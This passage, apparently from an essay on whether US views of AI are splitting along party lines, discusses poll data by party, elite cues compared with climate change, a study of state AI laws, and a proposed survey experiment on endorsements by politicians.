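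Republican signals are still mixed, since Trump, Hawley, Bannon and Donalds disagree in public. The conservative press hasn't united behind the AI industry either. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a right-wing news service, mocked Leading the Future's losses and quoted a critic who accused it of trying to intimidate legislators. That is only one article, and a proper test would count politicians in AI stories by party and outlet, as Merkley and Stecula did for Gore.

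The pattern also differs from climate in that Democrats may be the ones reacting to the other side, which the theory allows for. Their concern stood at 46% in both 2023 and 2024, then rose after Trump returned to office with the heads of several technology companies seated prominently at his inauguration. Republicans may have become less concerned because their own president favours AI, although their concern had begun to fall before he won. Job fears could also explain the Democratic rise. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs went from 58% to 75% in two years, while the Republican share barely changed.

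In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) give less weight to individual politicians in explaining party divisions. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Fewer than 2% of the legislators they contacted took part, so the survey is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what happened in the legislatures. Early AI bills won support from both parties because nobody yet knew which party would claim the issue. Sponsors relied on academics whom both sides respected and chose subjects that didn't revive old arguments. Cooperation became harder once AI became tied to subjects that one party already considered its own, lobbyists organised, and bills began to impose real obligations.

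The ABC poll supports their point about subject matter. Most Democrats and most Republicans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers. For economic inequality, the figures were 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans, a 30-point gap that was nearly twice the one on extinction. Sanders's attacks on billionaires therefore use one of the most divisive arguments available. Advocates can use the break-in at Hugging Face to make an argument that both parties accept.

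### A missing experiment

A survey experiment could show whether a politician's endorsement turns the other party against an AI policy, but experiments that link a party to such a policy are hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes close. Its researchers told some Americans about deceptive campaign uses of AI, attributed to either the Republican or the Democratic Party, and asked about a moratorium on AI. They predicted that support for a moratorium would rise whichever party was named. But this design links a party to the misuse of AI rather than to a policy.

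Researchers could directly test whether a politician's name changes support for an AI rule by describing one rule, such as outside audits of AI companies, and attributing it to Sanders, to Hawley or to nobody. If about 60% of Republicans support the rule without a name attached, researchers would need nearly 400 Republicans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop. A large polling firm could do this in a week, and it would be worth doing before voters' views become fixed.

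### Shared concern, divided leaders

Concern may still be shared across parties, since majorities of both agree on regulation and have recently moved together. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". Pew's series, however, suggests that a split may have begun. People with strong political views usually pick up their leaders' signals first, so an early split would look like the movement Pew found among liberals and conservatives. But liberal Democrats also changed their minds about jobs, so leaders may not be the cause.

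I think the parties are divided on some questions about AI and not on others. Republicans who wanted rules for companies still do, but they have become less worried about AI than Democrats and are much less willing to slow its development or work with foreign governments. Pollsters don't yet agree on whether voters favour one party on AI. *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a September poll from Rasmussen Reports, whose polls tend to favour Republicans, gave Democrats a significant advantage on the issue. The AP-NORC poll the same month found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage.

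That could change quickly after January 2027, when Democrats take over the congressional committees. If the hearings consist of Democrats questioning technology executives while Republicans defend them, Republican voters will get the same steady signal from Democrats that they got on climate change. Hawley and Maloy could make that less likely by joining the questioning.
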